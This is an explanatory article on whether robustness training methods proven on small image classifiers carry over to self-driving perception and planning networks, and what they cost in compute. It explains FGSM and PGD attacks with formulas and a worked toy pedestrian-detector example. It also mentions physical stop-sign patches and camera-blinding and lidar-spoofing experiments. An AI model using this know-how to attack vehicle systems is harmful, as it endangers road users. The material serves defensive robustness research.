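# Do regularisation and adversarial robustness methods transfer from small networks to driving systems?

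## What does it mean for a robustness method to transfer to a driving system?

Self-driving cars rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make an ordinarily trained network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and fog, rain or a dirty lens can also degrade its performance. Researchers have proposed many training methods to reduce this sensitivity and have shown most of them to work on image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture, often using tiny pictures. The standard test set MNIST holds handwritten digits 28 pixels on a side, and CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs 32 pixels on a side. A car's cameras deliver far larger images many times a second, and the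 car acts on its networks' outputs.

People who say that a method "transfers" from small networks to driving systems may mean quite different things. Telling these meanings apart requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### The parts of a driving system

A driving system's cameras supply the colour and detail needed for signs and traffic lights, its lidar and radar measure distance from reflected light and radio waves, and its satellite positioning and inertial unit give the car's location and motion. Perception networks turn these signals into a description of the scene. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, list the main perception tasks as localisation (where the car is on its map), object detection (a box and a label for each vehicle, pedestrian or sign) and semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel, such as road or pedestrian).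 Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Traditionally, engineers build and train each of these parts as a separate module. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this design with clear objectives and traceable failures, but notes that a detector can score better on detection without giving the planner anything more useful. Errors also pass from one module to the next, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that later stages can amplify noise from perception.

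An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one jointly trained network. DAVE-2, from 2016, took the image from a front-facing camera and returned a steering angle. Few current models work this way. UniAD, from 2023, still detects and tracks objects, builds a map and forecasts motion internally, but all of those parts were trained to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end when its parts are coupled in this way, even if it has internal structure. Current models usually output a trajectory, a series of points that the car should reach at set times, which a controller then follows.

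The newest form is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, built on a large network pretrained on images and text. Hu and colleagues write it as $a_t = H(F(x))$. The input $x$ combines camera images, the car's speed and steering state, a written instruction and sometimes lidar. The backbone $F$ fuses these into an internal representation, and the head $H$ turns that into the action $a_t$, given as waypoints, control values or words. Some VLAs do all of this in one model. In dual-system designs, a slow vision-language model processes the whole scene and guides a separate, faster planner. Among the models *ExploreVLA* (2026) reviews, EMMA does detection and planning in a single vision-language model, while AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 produce written reasoning along with the trajectory.

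A driving system's architecture determines what a robustness method can act on. Engineers can harden the detector in a modular system without changing anything else, but in an end-to-end model they have to decide which output to protect, usually the planned path.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds a model recorded driving and compares its output with what the human driver did. The next frame comes from the recording whatever the model decides. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, in simulation or on a track, so each decision changes the next image. Open-loop tests are repeatable and need few resources, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) also warns that a good open-loop score does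 not necessarily mean good driving.

A closed-loop result can be worse or better than the open-loop score suggests. Suppose a perturbed steering network leaves the car pointing one degree off the direction of its lane. At 20 metres per second, the car drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second, and a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in under two and a half seconds. An open-loop test records a small error on each frame. In a closed-loop test, the car either leaves the lane or, if the network steers back once the view is off-centre, wobbles harmlessly.

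Some tests combine recorded traffic with simulation. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles replay recorded trajectories while a simulator generates what the tested car sees. The car's errors accumulate, but the other vehicles don't brake or swerve to avoid it.

### Budgets, FGSM and PGD

Standard training minimises a network's average loss on unperturbed training data, where loss measures how wrong an output is. Clean performance is how well the trained network does on unperturbed inputs. Regularisation is any change to training that favours simpler or smoother functions, such as a penalty on large weights or steep gradients. Engineers mostly use it to improve performance on examples outside the training data, which does not necessarily help against inputs designed to cause errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that dropout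 (switching off random units during training), pretraining and averaging several models did not significantly reduce vulnerability to such inputs.

Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness need to be measured separately. Corruption robustness is performance under noise, blur, weather and lighting changes that occur without an attacker. Adversarial robustness is performance under the worst perturbation that an attack finds within a budget, ε. The budget is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm and unit. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. For example, a budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. How noticeable a perturbation is depends on the data as well as the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about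 64 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They justified this budget by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white, but anyone would notice a change of that size in a road scene.

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. A final step clips the result to the valid range, 0 to 255 for an ordinary image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

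A toy pedestrian detector takes three pixels, $x = (120, 60, 250)$, and has weights $w = (0.05, -0.04, 0.02)$ and an offset of −8. Its score is 6 − 2.4 + 5 − 8 = 0.6. A positive score means "pedestrian", which is correct for this image. The logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ is 0.44, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.018, 0.014, −0.007). The signs are (−, +, −), so FGSM with a budget of 8 per pixel gives $x_{\text{adv}} = (112, 68, 242)$. The new score is 5.6 − 2.72 + 4.84 − 8 = −0.28. The loss has nearly doubled, to 0.84, and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian. No pixel needed clipping here, but raising a pixel from 250 by 8 would have required clipping it to 255.

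Random noise of the same size has much less effect. There are eight ways to move three pixels by plus or minus 8, and only the combination that FGSM picked turns this score negative. This difference grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues show that a chosen perturbation shifts a linear score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. In their MNIST experiments, a network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, one trained with random noise of plus or minus ε on each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%. Tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness.

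For a linear model like the toy detector, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

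If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ reduces the change to ε. With α = 2, PGD on the toy detector reaches the same result as FGSM after four steps and stays there. On deep networks, PGD generally finds more damaging inputs than FGSM.

How close PGD comes to the true worst case has to be judged from experiments. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. A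 robustness figure measured with PGD is best read as an upper bound, because a stronger attack can only lower it.

Adversarial training applies these attacks during training, so that the network learns to minimise the loss that the attacks maximise. In driving research, "adversarial training" can also mean training a driving policy in simulation against traffic that a generator steers towards collisions, as Mei, Nie and colleagues describe in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026).

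### Attackers and weather

FGSM and PGD as written above are digital attacks, which alter the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. To use one against a car, an attacker needs access to the image stream or the software. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, name over-the-air updates and communication between vehicles as possible routes.

A physical patch needs no such access. It is a printed pattern or sticker placed in the scene. In 2018, for example, Eykholt and colleagues altered a stop sign so that a vision network misread it. The attacker cannot change the background, and the pattern has to work as distance, angle and light change. But a patch can entirely replace the pixels it covers, so there is no particular reason to expect a defence trained for changes of 8/255 per pixel to stop it. Attackers can also target the sensors. Deng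 and colleagues describe experiments that blinded cameras with intense light and others that made lidar report walls that were not there. Training a camera network on perturbed images does not prevent false lidar returns.

Natural corruptions involve no attacker. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) describe changes in weather and camera set-up as a mismatch between a network's training data and the data it receives on the road, and treat malicious inputs as a separate problem.

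That division is roughly the one between safety and security. Digital perturbations and patches are security matters, because the risk depends on an attacker's access, skill and motive. For rain, glare and sensor noise, which are safety matters, the risk depends on how often the conditions occur and how badly the car copes. The two categories overlap somewhat, since low sun and an attacker's lamp can overexpose a camera in much the same way. Engineers may also reasonably run a digital attack purely as a stress test, but a good result supports a safety claim only to the extent that the worst-case images resemble those a car encounters on the road. Houben and colleagues note that the images used in adversarial training need not be ones that could occur in deployment.

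### What "transfer" can claim

The claim may be that a training method that worked on a CIFAR-10 classifier also works on a larger network with a different task, such as detecting objects in full-size road images. To support it, researchers can train the detector twice on the same data, with and without the method, and compare clean performance and adversarial robustness at the same budget under an attack at least as strong as PGD. The new task also changes what counts as an error. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a detector can miss an object, misplace it or report one that does not exist. Errors are even harder to define for a planner, because the recorded path is one human driver's choice among several, as Guan and colleagues stress, and a path two metres away may be just as safe. An attack that only pushes the plan away from the recorded path could therefore count as successful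 without creating any danger, and a defence against it might not make the driving any safer.

A claim about weights is different. Engineers often start a detector or planner from a backbone, a pretrained feature extractor, and then train further on driving data. If somebody has already paid for the adversarial training of that backbone, the finished model might inherit its robustness at no extra cost. It might also lose it, because the later training changes the weights or because the new layers on top are themselves fragile. Robustness scores for the backbone as a classifier cannot settle this. The attack has to run through the whole finished model, and the fair comparison is the same model on a backbone with standard training. (Security researchers use "transferability" for something else again, namely that a perturbation computed on one network often fools another.)

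Passengers care whether the vehicle drives more safely with the more robust component. Component scores are weak evidence of this, because missing a parked car on the far side of the road may make no difference to the vehicle's plan, while detecting one pedestrian half a second late may be fatal. If the robust component performs worse on clean inputs, the car also has that worse performance on every ordinary kilometre, in exchange for protection against inputs it may never encounter. The relevant evidence is a closed-loop comparison that changes only the component and measures collisions and completed routes on both clean and perturbed inputs.

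Evidence of this last kind is scarce. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 115 papers on defences, of which 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems, and only one of those 33 was published before 2020. They found that most evaluations, even of defences designed for these systems, concentrated on perception and did not systematically trace the effects through to planning and control.

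## Which regularisers can be added to training at little cost?

Each step of standard training takes two passes through the network: a forward pass, which computes outputs and a loss for a batch of images, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight. In adversarial training, each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so a training step against three-step PGD needs eight passes. Regularisation and augmentation are meant to improve robustness without running an attack. Some of these methods barely increase the computation needed for training, while others more than double it.

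### Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing

None of these three methods needs an extra pass. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The penalty's gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so each update pulls every weight slightly towards zero. A network with smaller weights amplifies its input less, but this may not make it more robust. If we halve the toy pedestrian detector's three weights and its offset, the score for the original image falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 lowers it to −0.14 instead of −0.28. The detector still misses the pedestrian, because shrinking all its parameters together reduces its confidence without moving its decision boundary. In a deep network, weight decay does not shrink all the parameters in proportion, so the boundary can move, but nothing in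 the penalty pushes it away from the training images.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compared input gradients across training methods, using a sparsity score that is higher when the gradient is concentrated on fewer pixels. The score was about 0.12 with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and a total-variation penalty, which acts on the slopes of the network's function rather than on its weights, raised it to 0.22. Both methods also improved robustness.

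Dropout multiplies each unit's output by $m/(1-p)$ during training, where $m$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, so the network learns not to depend on any single unit. An adversarial perturbation shifts many units slightly, all in a harmful direction, so it is unsurprising that Goodfellow and colleagues saw no significant benefit from dropout.

Label smoothing changes the target. As Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, describe it, the method mixes the correct label with a uniform distribution over all $K$ classes:

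$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Under ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, so training keeps widening it. The loss with these smoothed labels is lowest when the gap is ln 91, or about 4.5. This again limits confidence, which matters mainly because weak attacks can fail against overconfident networks for reasons unrelated to robustness.

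Zheng and colleagues' own method has "adversarial" in its name, but it perturbs the weights rather than the image. It minimises the worst loss within a small ball around the current weights. Finding that worst point takes $N$ extra forward and backward passes, so $N = 1$ doubles the compute per step. They tested the method for clean accuracy on small-image classifiers. A loss that stays flat when the weights change can still be steep when the image changes, so these results provide little evidence about attacks on a camera.

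### Noise, corruptions and consistency

Noise augmentation trains on $x + \eta$, where η is random noise with mean zero and variance σ² for each pixel. It needs no extra passes, because only the images change. A Taylor expansion shows what the network learns from it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\eta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The slope term averages to zero because random changes push the loss down as often as up. The remaining term is an average over all directions, and it is small in the toy detector. Moving each pixel up or down by 8 at random raises the loss by 0.03 on average, while the combination of changes found by FGSM raises it by 0.41. Training on noisy images therefore trains the network only weakly to resist the combination an attacker would choose. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST result, where noise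 training barely reduced the error under FGSM.

Corruption augmentation replaces the noise with blur, fog, contrast changes and the like, again at no cost beyond preparing the images. Zheng and colleagues mention two relatives: cutout, which masks random regions of an image, and mixup, which moves each training image some way towards another one. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, sends an image through several random chains of simple operations, blends the results with the original, and adds a consistency loss. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, write such losses in a common form, which gives a training objective like this:

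$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(T_1(x)),\, f(T_2(x))\big)$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are two random alterations of the same image, and $D$ measures how much the model's predictions for them differ. Stability training compares the clean image with a noisy copy, which takes four passes. AugMix compares the original with two blended copies, which takes six. The disagreement term needs no label, so engineers could in principle apply it to a planned path as easily as to a predicted class.

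A network can give consistent predictions across altered copies of an image without being robust to attack. Tack and colleagues added the consistency loss to adversarial training of a small residual network, PreAct-ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 85.41% to 88.01%, but accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 fell from 55.18% to 53.11%. It rose to 56.38% only when they attacked both copies before comparing them, which brings back the computation that the attack requires. They did not design the experiment to measure the loss on its own, so it doesn't show how much the loss would help a network with standard training. It does suggest measuring both kinds of robustness when both matter, since the same change can improve one measure and worsen another.

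### From adversarial loss to a gradient penalty

An input-gradient penalty comes closer to the adversarial problem, and a short calculation shows why. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

The budget lets each $\delta_i$ lie anywhere between −ε and ε. To make the sum as large as possible, the attacker sets each $\delta_i$ to ε with the same sign as $g_i$, which is exactly the FGSM perturbation. Each pixel then contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$, so

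$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The left side is what adversarial training minimises, and the right side contains only the clean image. A network that minimises the right side is therefore training against small perturbations without anybody having to construct one. (For an ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient takes the place of the ℓ1 norm.)

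In the toy detector the loss is 0.437 and the absolute gradients of the three pixels add up to 0.039. Multiplying that sum by the budget and adding the loss gives the estimate:

| Budget per pixel | Estimated worst loss | Actual worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.521 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.616 |
| 8 | 0.749 | 0.843 |

The first-order expansion leaves out the curvature of the loss, so its error grows with ε², or about fourfold each time the budget ε doubles. The penalty is a good substitute for an attack when the budget is small or the loss is nearly linear within it.

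A network can also reduce the gradient penalty on images it already classifies correctly by becoming more confident, without becoming more robust. For example, multiplying the toy detector's weights and offset by ten raises the score to 6 and lowers the loss to 0.002. The gradient penalty at a budget of 8 is then only 0.022, because the loss curve is almost flat for confident, correct answers. Yet the same FGSM perturbation lowers the score to −2.8 and raises the loss to 2.86.

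Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, penalise a different gradient, that of $\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, where $f_i$ is the score of class $i$. They argue that the usual penalty restrains fragile features only for the labelled class. Their penalty also partly avoids the loophole, because its gradient averages the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by predicted probability, and does not vanish as the network grows confident. They tested it on small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of face photographs.

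### Weight decay under weak and strong attacks

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained several versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier with different regularisers and attacked each one at ε = 4/255. The classifier was WRN-28, a 28-layer wide residual network. PGD used nine back-propagations, and the "corrected" attacks fix technical faults that can make FGSM and PGD fail. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

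| Training | Clean | FGSM | Corrected FGSM | PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 91.65 | 21.90 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 93.64 | 31.47 | 20.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52 | 47.83 | 36.46 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 31.50 | 9.86 | 7.50 | 2.25 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75 | 24.93 | 23.18 | 12.80 | 12.79 |
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 67.62 | 66.46 | 65.58 | 64.82 |

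Under PGD, ordinary weight decay leaves about two images in 10,000 correctly classified, the same as no regulariser, and a gradient penalty protects better than even heavy weight decay. Testing with FGSM alone would wrongly suggest that weight decay gives worthwhile protection with no drawback, and that a heavy dose is almost twice as good as a gradient penalty.

Two faults inflate the figures in the FGSM column. One is a loss so close to zero that the computer cannot calculate a useful gradient. If we multiply the toy detector's weights and offset by 50, its score is 30, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of "pedestrian" rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, which gives FGSM no direction in which to change the image, although the perturbation it found before the multiplication would still turn the score negative. Lee and Chandrakasan found that many of the images on which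 FGSM had failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$. Their main correction computes the gradient with the second most likely class as the target, which makes the loss large again.

However, this fault cannot explain weight decay's apparent advantage, because weight decay limits the large weights that cause the fault. With the corrections, the unregularised network lost 16 points and the network with weight decay lost 11, so the gap between them under FGSM widened.

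The advantage comes from FGSM's single step, which can end at a harmless image when the gradient changes direction along the way, even though PGD would find a damaging image close by. Excessive weight decay, whose strength increases during training, shows the effect most clearly. In a test with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five PGD iterations left that network with 7.11% accuracy, against 0.12% for the network with no regulariser. After 100 iterations, its accuracy was below 0.1%. Weight decay had made the damaging images harder to find in a few steps but had not removed them. Lee and Chandrakasan do not explain why weight decay curves the loss in this way.

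Other defences have failed similarly. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many published methods relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attack, and that their robustness figures collapsed under stronger attacks. Researchers now commonly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks, some of which do not use gradients. The input-gradient penalty's score hardly changed when Lee and Chandrakasan corrected their attacks, so the kinds of masking they studied do not explain it. But its 12.8% is far below adversarial training's 65%.

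### The gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained a much better result with almost the same penalty. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, and a Swin-B, a transformer network of medium size. Their loss was

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

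with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. Apart from the two weights, this is the expression that the first-order expansion produces. The researchers compared it with training against three-step PGD, and started both from a network with standard training.

| Swin-B, ImageNet | Clean | AutoAttack 1/255 | AutoAttack 2/255 | AutoAttack 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
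|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the computing time. The shortfall grows with the perturbation budget, as the expansion predicts, but in a separate test with 100-step PGD it stayed below ten percentage points at every budget up to 32/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the two methods might not be nearly tied at 1/255 if the adversarial training were done at that smaller budget.

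Training with the penalty takes over a third less computing than PGD training, but more than twice as much as standard training. The penalty is itself a gradient, and training has to differentiate it again to find out how the weights affect it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for this, and their measured time per batch is about two and a half times that of standard training. Both the penalty and PGD training also lowered clean accuracy by between six and seven percentage points. Strengthening the penalty was a poor trade, because accuracy under AutoAttack rose only slightly, to 52.48%, while clean accuracy fell to 76.28%.

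The result also depends on the network. The same penalty failed on a ResNet-50 whose activation function has a sharp corner, and the WRN-28 in the earlier comparison was of the same general type.

A more surprising experiment in the same study penalised the direction of a class score's gradient but not its size, so that the gradient would line up with the edges in the image. This network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. *DeepDefense* (2025) similarly uses a regulariser that aligns gradients with features layer by layer.

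### Jacobian and curvature penalties

A Jacobian penalty acts on each of a network's output scores, rather than on the single loss value computed from them. It adds $\lambda \|J\|_F^2$ to the loss, where $J$ contains the slope of every score with respect to every pixel and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes. Unlike the loss gradient, these slopes do not vanish when the network is confident, so confidence alone does not make the penalty small. Computing $J$ exactly takes one backward pass per output, which is practical for ten classes but not for a road scene with a label at every pixel. A random combination of the outputs gives an estimate of the penalty with about as much computation as the input-gradient penalty.

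In the toy detector the Jacobian is just the list of weights, so penalising it is the same as weight decay. In a deep network the two come apart. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write a network of simple on-off units as a product:

$$F = W_L\,\Sigma_{L-1}\,W_{L-1}\cdots\Sigma_1\,W_1$$

Each $W$ contains one layer's weights, and each Σ shows which units are active for the given image. Weight decay shrinks each $W$ separately, whereas a Jacobian penalty acts on the product of the $W$ and Σ matrices, which determines how much the network amplifies a perturbation.

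Curvature penalties deal with the error that the first-order expansion leaves behind. A common form compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance $h$ away in a direction $z$:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

If the two gradients agree, the loss is nearly straight in that direction, so an attacker learns about as much from one step as from many. This alone does not make a network robust, because the loss can still rise steeply. The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate through two gradients instead of one. This takes eight or nine passes, counted the same way as the five for the input-gradient penalty, which is about as many as three-step PGD.

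There is less evidence for Jacobian and curvature penalties than for the plain gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe earlier work on gradient and Jacobian penalties as inconclusive or weak on large datasets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) includes an explicit curvature penalty in its comparisons, but it measures how easily an attack changes the map of pixels that supposedly explains a decision. An attack can change the decision without changing that map, so these results don't show accuracy under attack.

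Johnson and Rim try to avoid the second differentiation. When perturbing an image switches off one unit, the product $F$ changes in a simple way that the network's weights already determine. They use this to find a few sensitive directions during the forward pass, and penalise the network's response along them. To check that these directions matter, they removed the directions from attack perturbations, and the attacks' success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions only lowered it to 25.42%.

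Johnson and Rim's penalty takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but fell behind each above those limits. All the experiments used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method transfers to higher-resolution images.

### Lipschitz constraints

The penalties so far flatten the network around its training images and hope that it stays flat elsewhere. A Lipschitz constraint limits the slope everywhere. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

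$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2 \le K\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on $K$ for the whole network. Spectral normalisation makes use of this by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. A running estimate of that value costs a couple of small multiplications per step and no extra pass.

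The product of the layers' maximum stretch factors can greatly overestimate how much the whole network stretches its input. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and divides its second by ten, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch an input by a factor of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they shrink both inputs to a fifth. Johnson and Rim argue that constraining layers one by one therefore restricts a network more than robustness requires, which limits what it can learn. The WRN-28 with spectral normalisation fits this argument, since it lost four points of clean accuracy and scored only 2.25% under the corrected PGD attack.

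Even with a small Lipschitz constant $K$, the correct class also has to lead by a wide enough margin. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that guarantees that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,K$ can change a correct label. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 amounts to an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.87, so a network with $K = 1$ needs a margin of 1.23 to be guaranteed safe from it. If halving $K$ also halves the margin, the guarantee is no stronger, which is the same problem the toy detector had with weight decay.

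Researchers have built networks whose Lipschitz bound is tight from the start, mostly by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of such layers in *Lipschitz Thinking* and point out that a robustness guarantee then takes only a single forward pass. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training was the computationally demanding part. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. Their method updates each matrix directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, and it let them train networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet.

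At an ℓ2 budget of 1, they improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to eight percentage points in certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and provably safe. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, that budget changes each value by less than 1/255, whereas the ImageNet results for the gradient penalty allowed changes of up to 4/255.

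ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, take another route. Accurate bounds for a whole network usually require a very large optimisation problem (a semidefinite program), which scales badly. They replace it with smaller problems in randomly chosen subspaces, and report competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

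Lipschitz constraints have also been applied to a driving task. Massena and colleagues trained a constrained segmentation network on Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street scenes, and reported competitive pixel accuracy.

### Costs compared

Passes are counted per training step, and standard training takes two, one forward and one backward. The counts for consistency, Jacobian and curvature losses follow from their formulas, and running times vary with the implementation.

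| Method | Passes | Robustness targeted | Largest model and task, with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2 | None directly | WRN-28, CIFAR-10: gain under FGSM, none under PGD |
| Dropout | 2 | None directly | No significant gain in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests |
| Label smoothing | 2 | None directly | A standard aid to clean accuracy |
| Noise augmentation | 2 | Random noise | MNIST: slight gain under FGSM |
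| Consistency loss | 4 to 6 | Noise and corruptions | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, with adversarial training: clean accuracy up, PGD accuracy down |
| Input-gradient penalty | 5 | Small adversarial perturbations | Swin-B, ImageNet: 51.58% under AutoAttack at 4/255 |
| Jacobian penalty | About 5 if estimated | Small adversarial perturbations | Small classifiers; weak or inconclusive on large datasets |
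| Curvature penalty | About 8 or 9 | Adversarial perturbations | ResNet-34: tested on the stability of explanations |
| Johnson and Rim's penalty | 2.8 PGD steps | Very small ℓ2 perturbations | MNIST: matches three-step PGD training up to a 2% budget |
| Spectral normalisation | 2, plus small multiplications | Small ℓ2 perturbations | WRN-28, CIFAR-10: 2.25% under corrected PGD |
| Orthogonal layers | 2, plus up to five matrix multiplications per update in LipNeXt | Certified ℓ2 perturbations | LipNeXt, 1 to 2 billion parameters, ImageNet; segmentation on Cityscapes |

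## How cheap can adversarial training be made?

A gradient penalty approximates the effect of an attack, while adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of images. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on image $x_i$. The outer minimum is the lowest average of these worst losses that any choice of weights can achieve. Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD. Each batch goes through $k$ attack steps with the weights fixed, followed by one ordinary weight update on the perturbed images.

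Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, so training against $k$-step PGD takes $k+1$ forward-backward rounds per update, compared with two for FGSM training and one for standard training. A model that takes 100 GPU-hours to train normally would need about 200 with FGSM, 400 with three-step PGD and 1,100 with ten-step PGD for the same number of updates. Measured times are fairly close to this count. Three-step PGD training of the Swin-B took 3.9 times as long per batch as standard training, and in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took 6.9 times as long as standard training. The paper also mentions a team that used 128 GPUs to train an ImageNet network against 30-step PGD.

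### "Free" training and random starts

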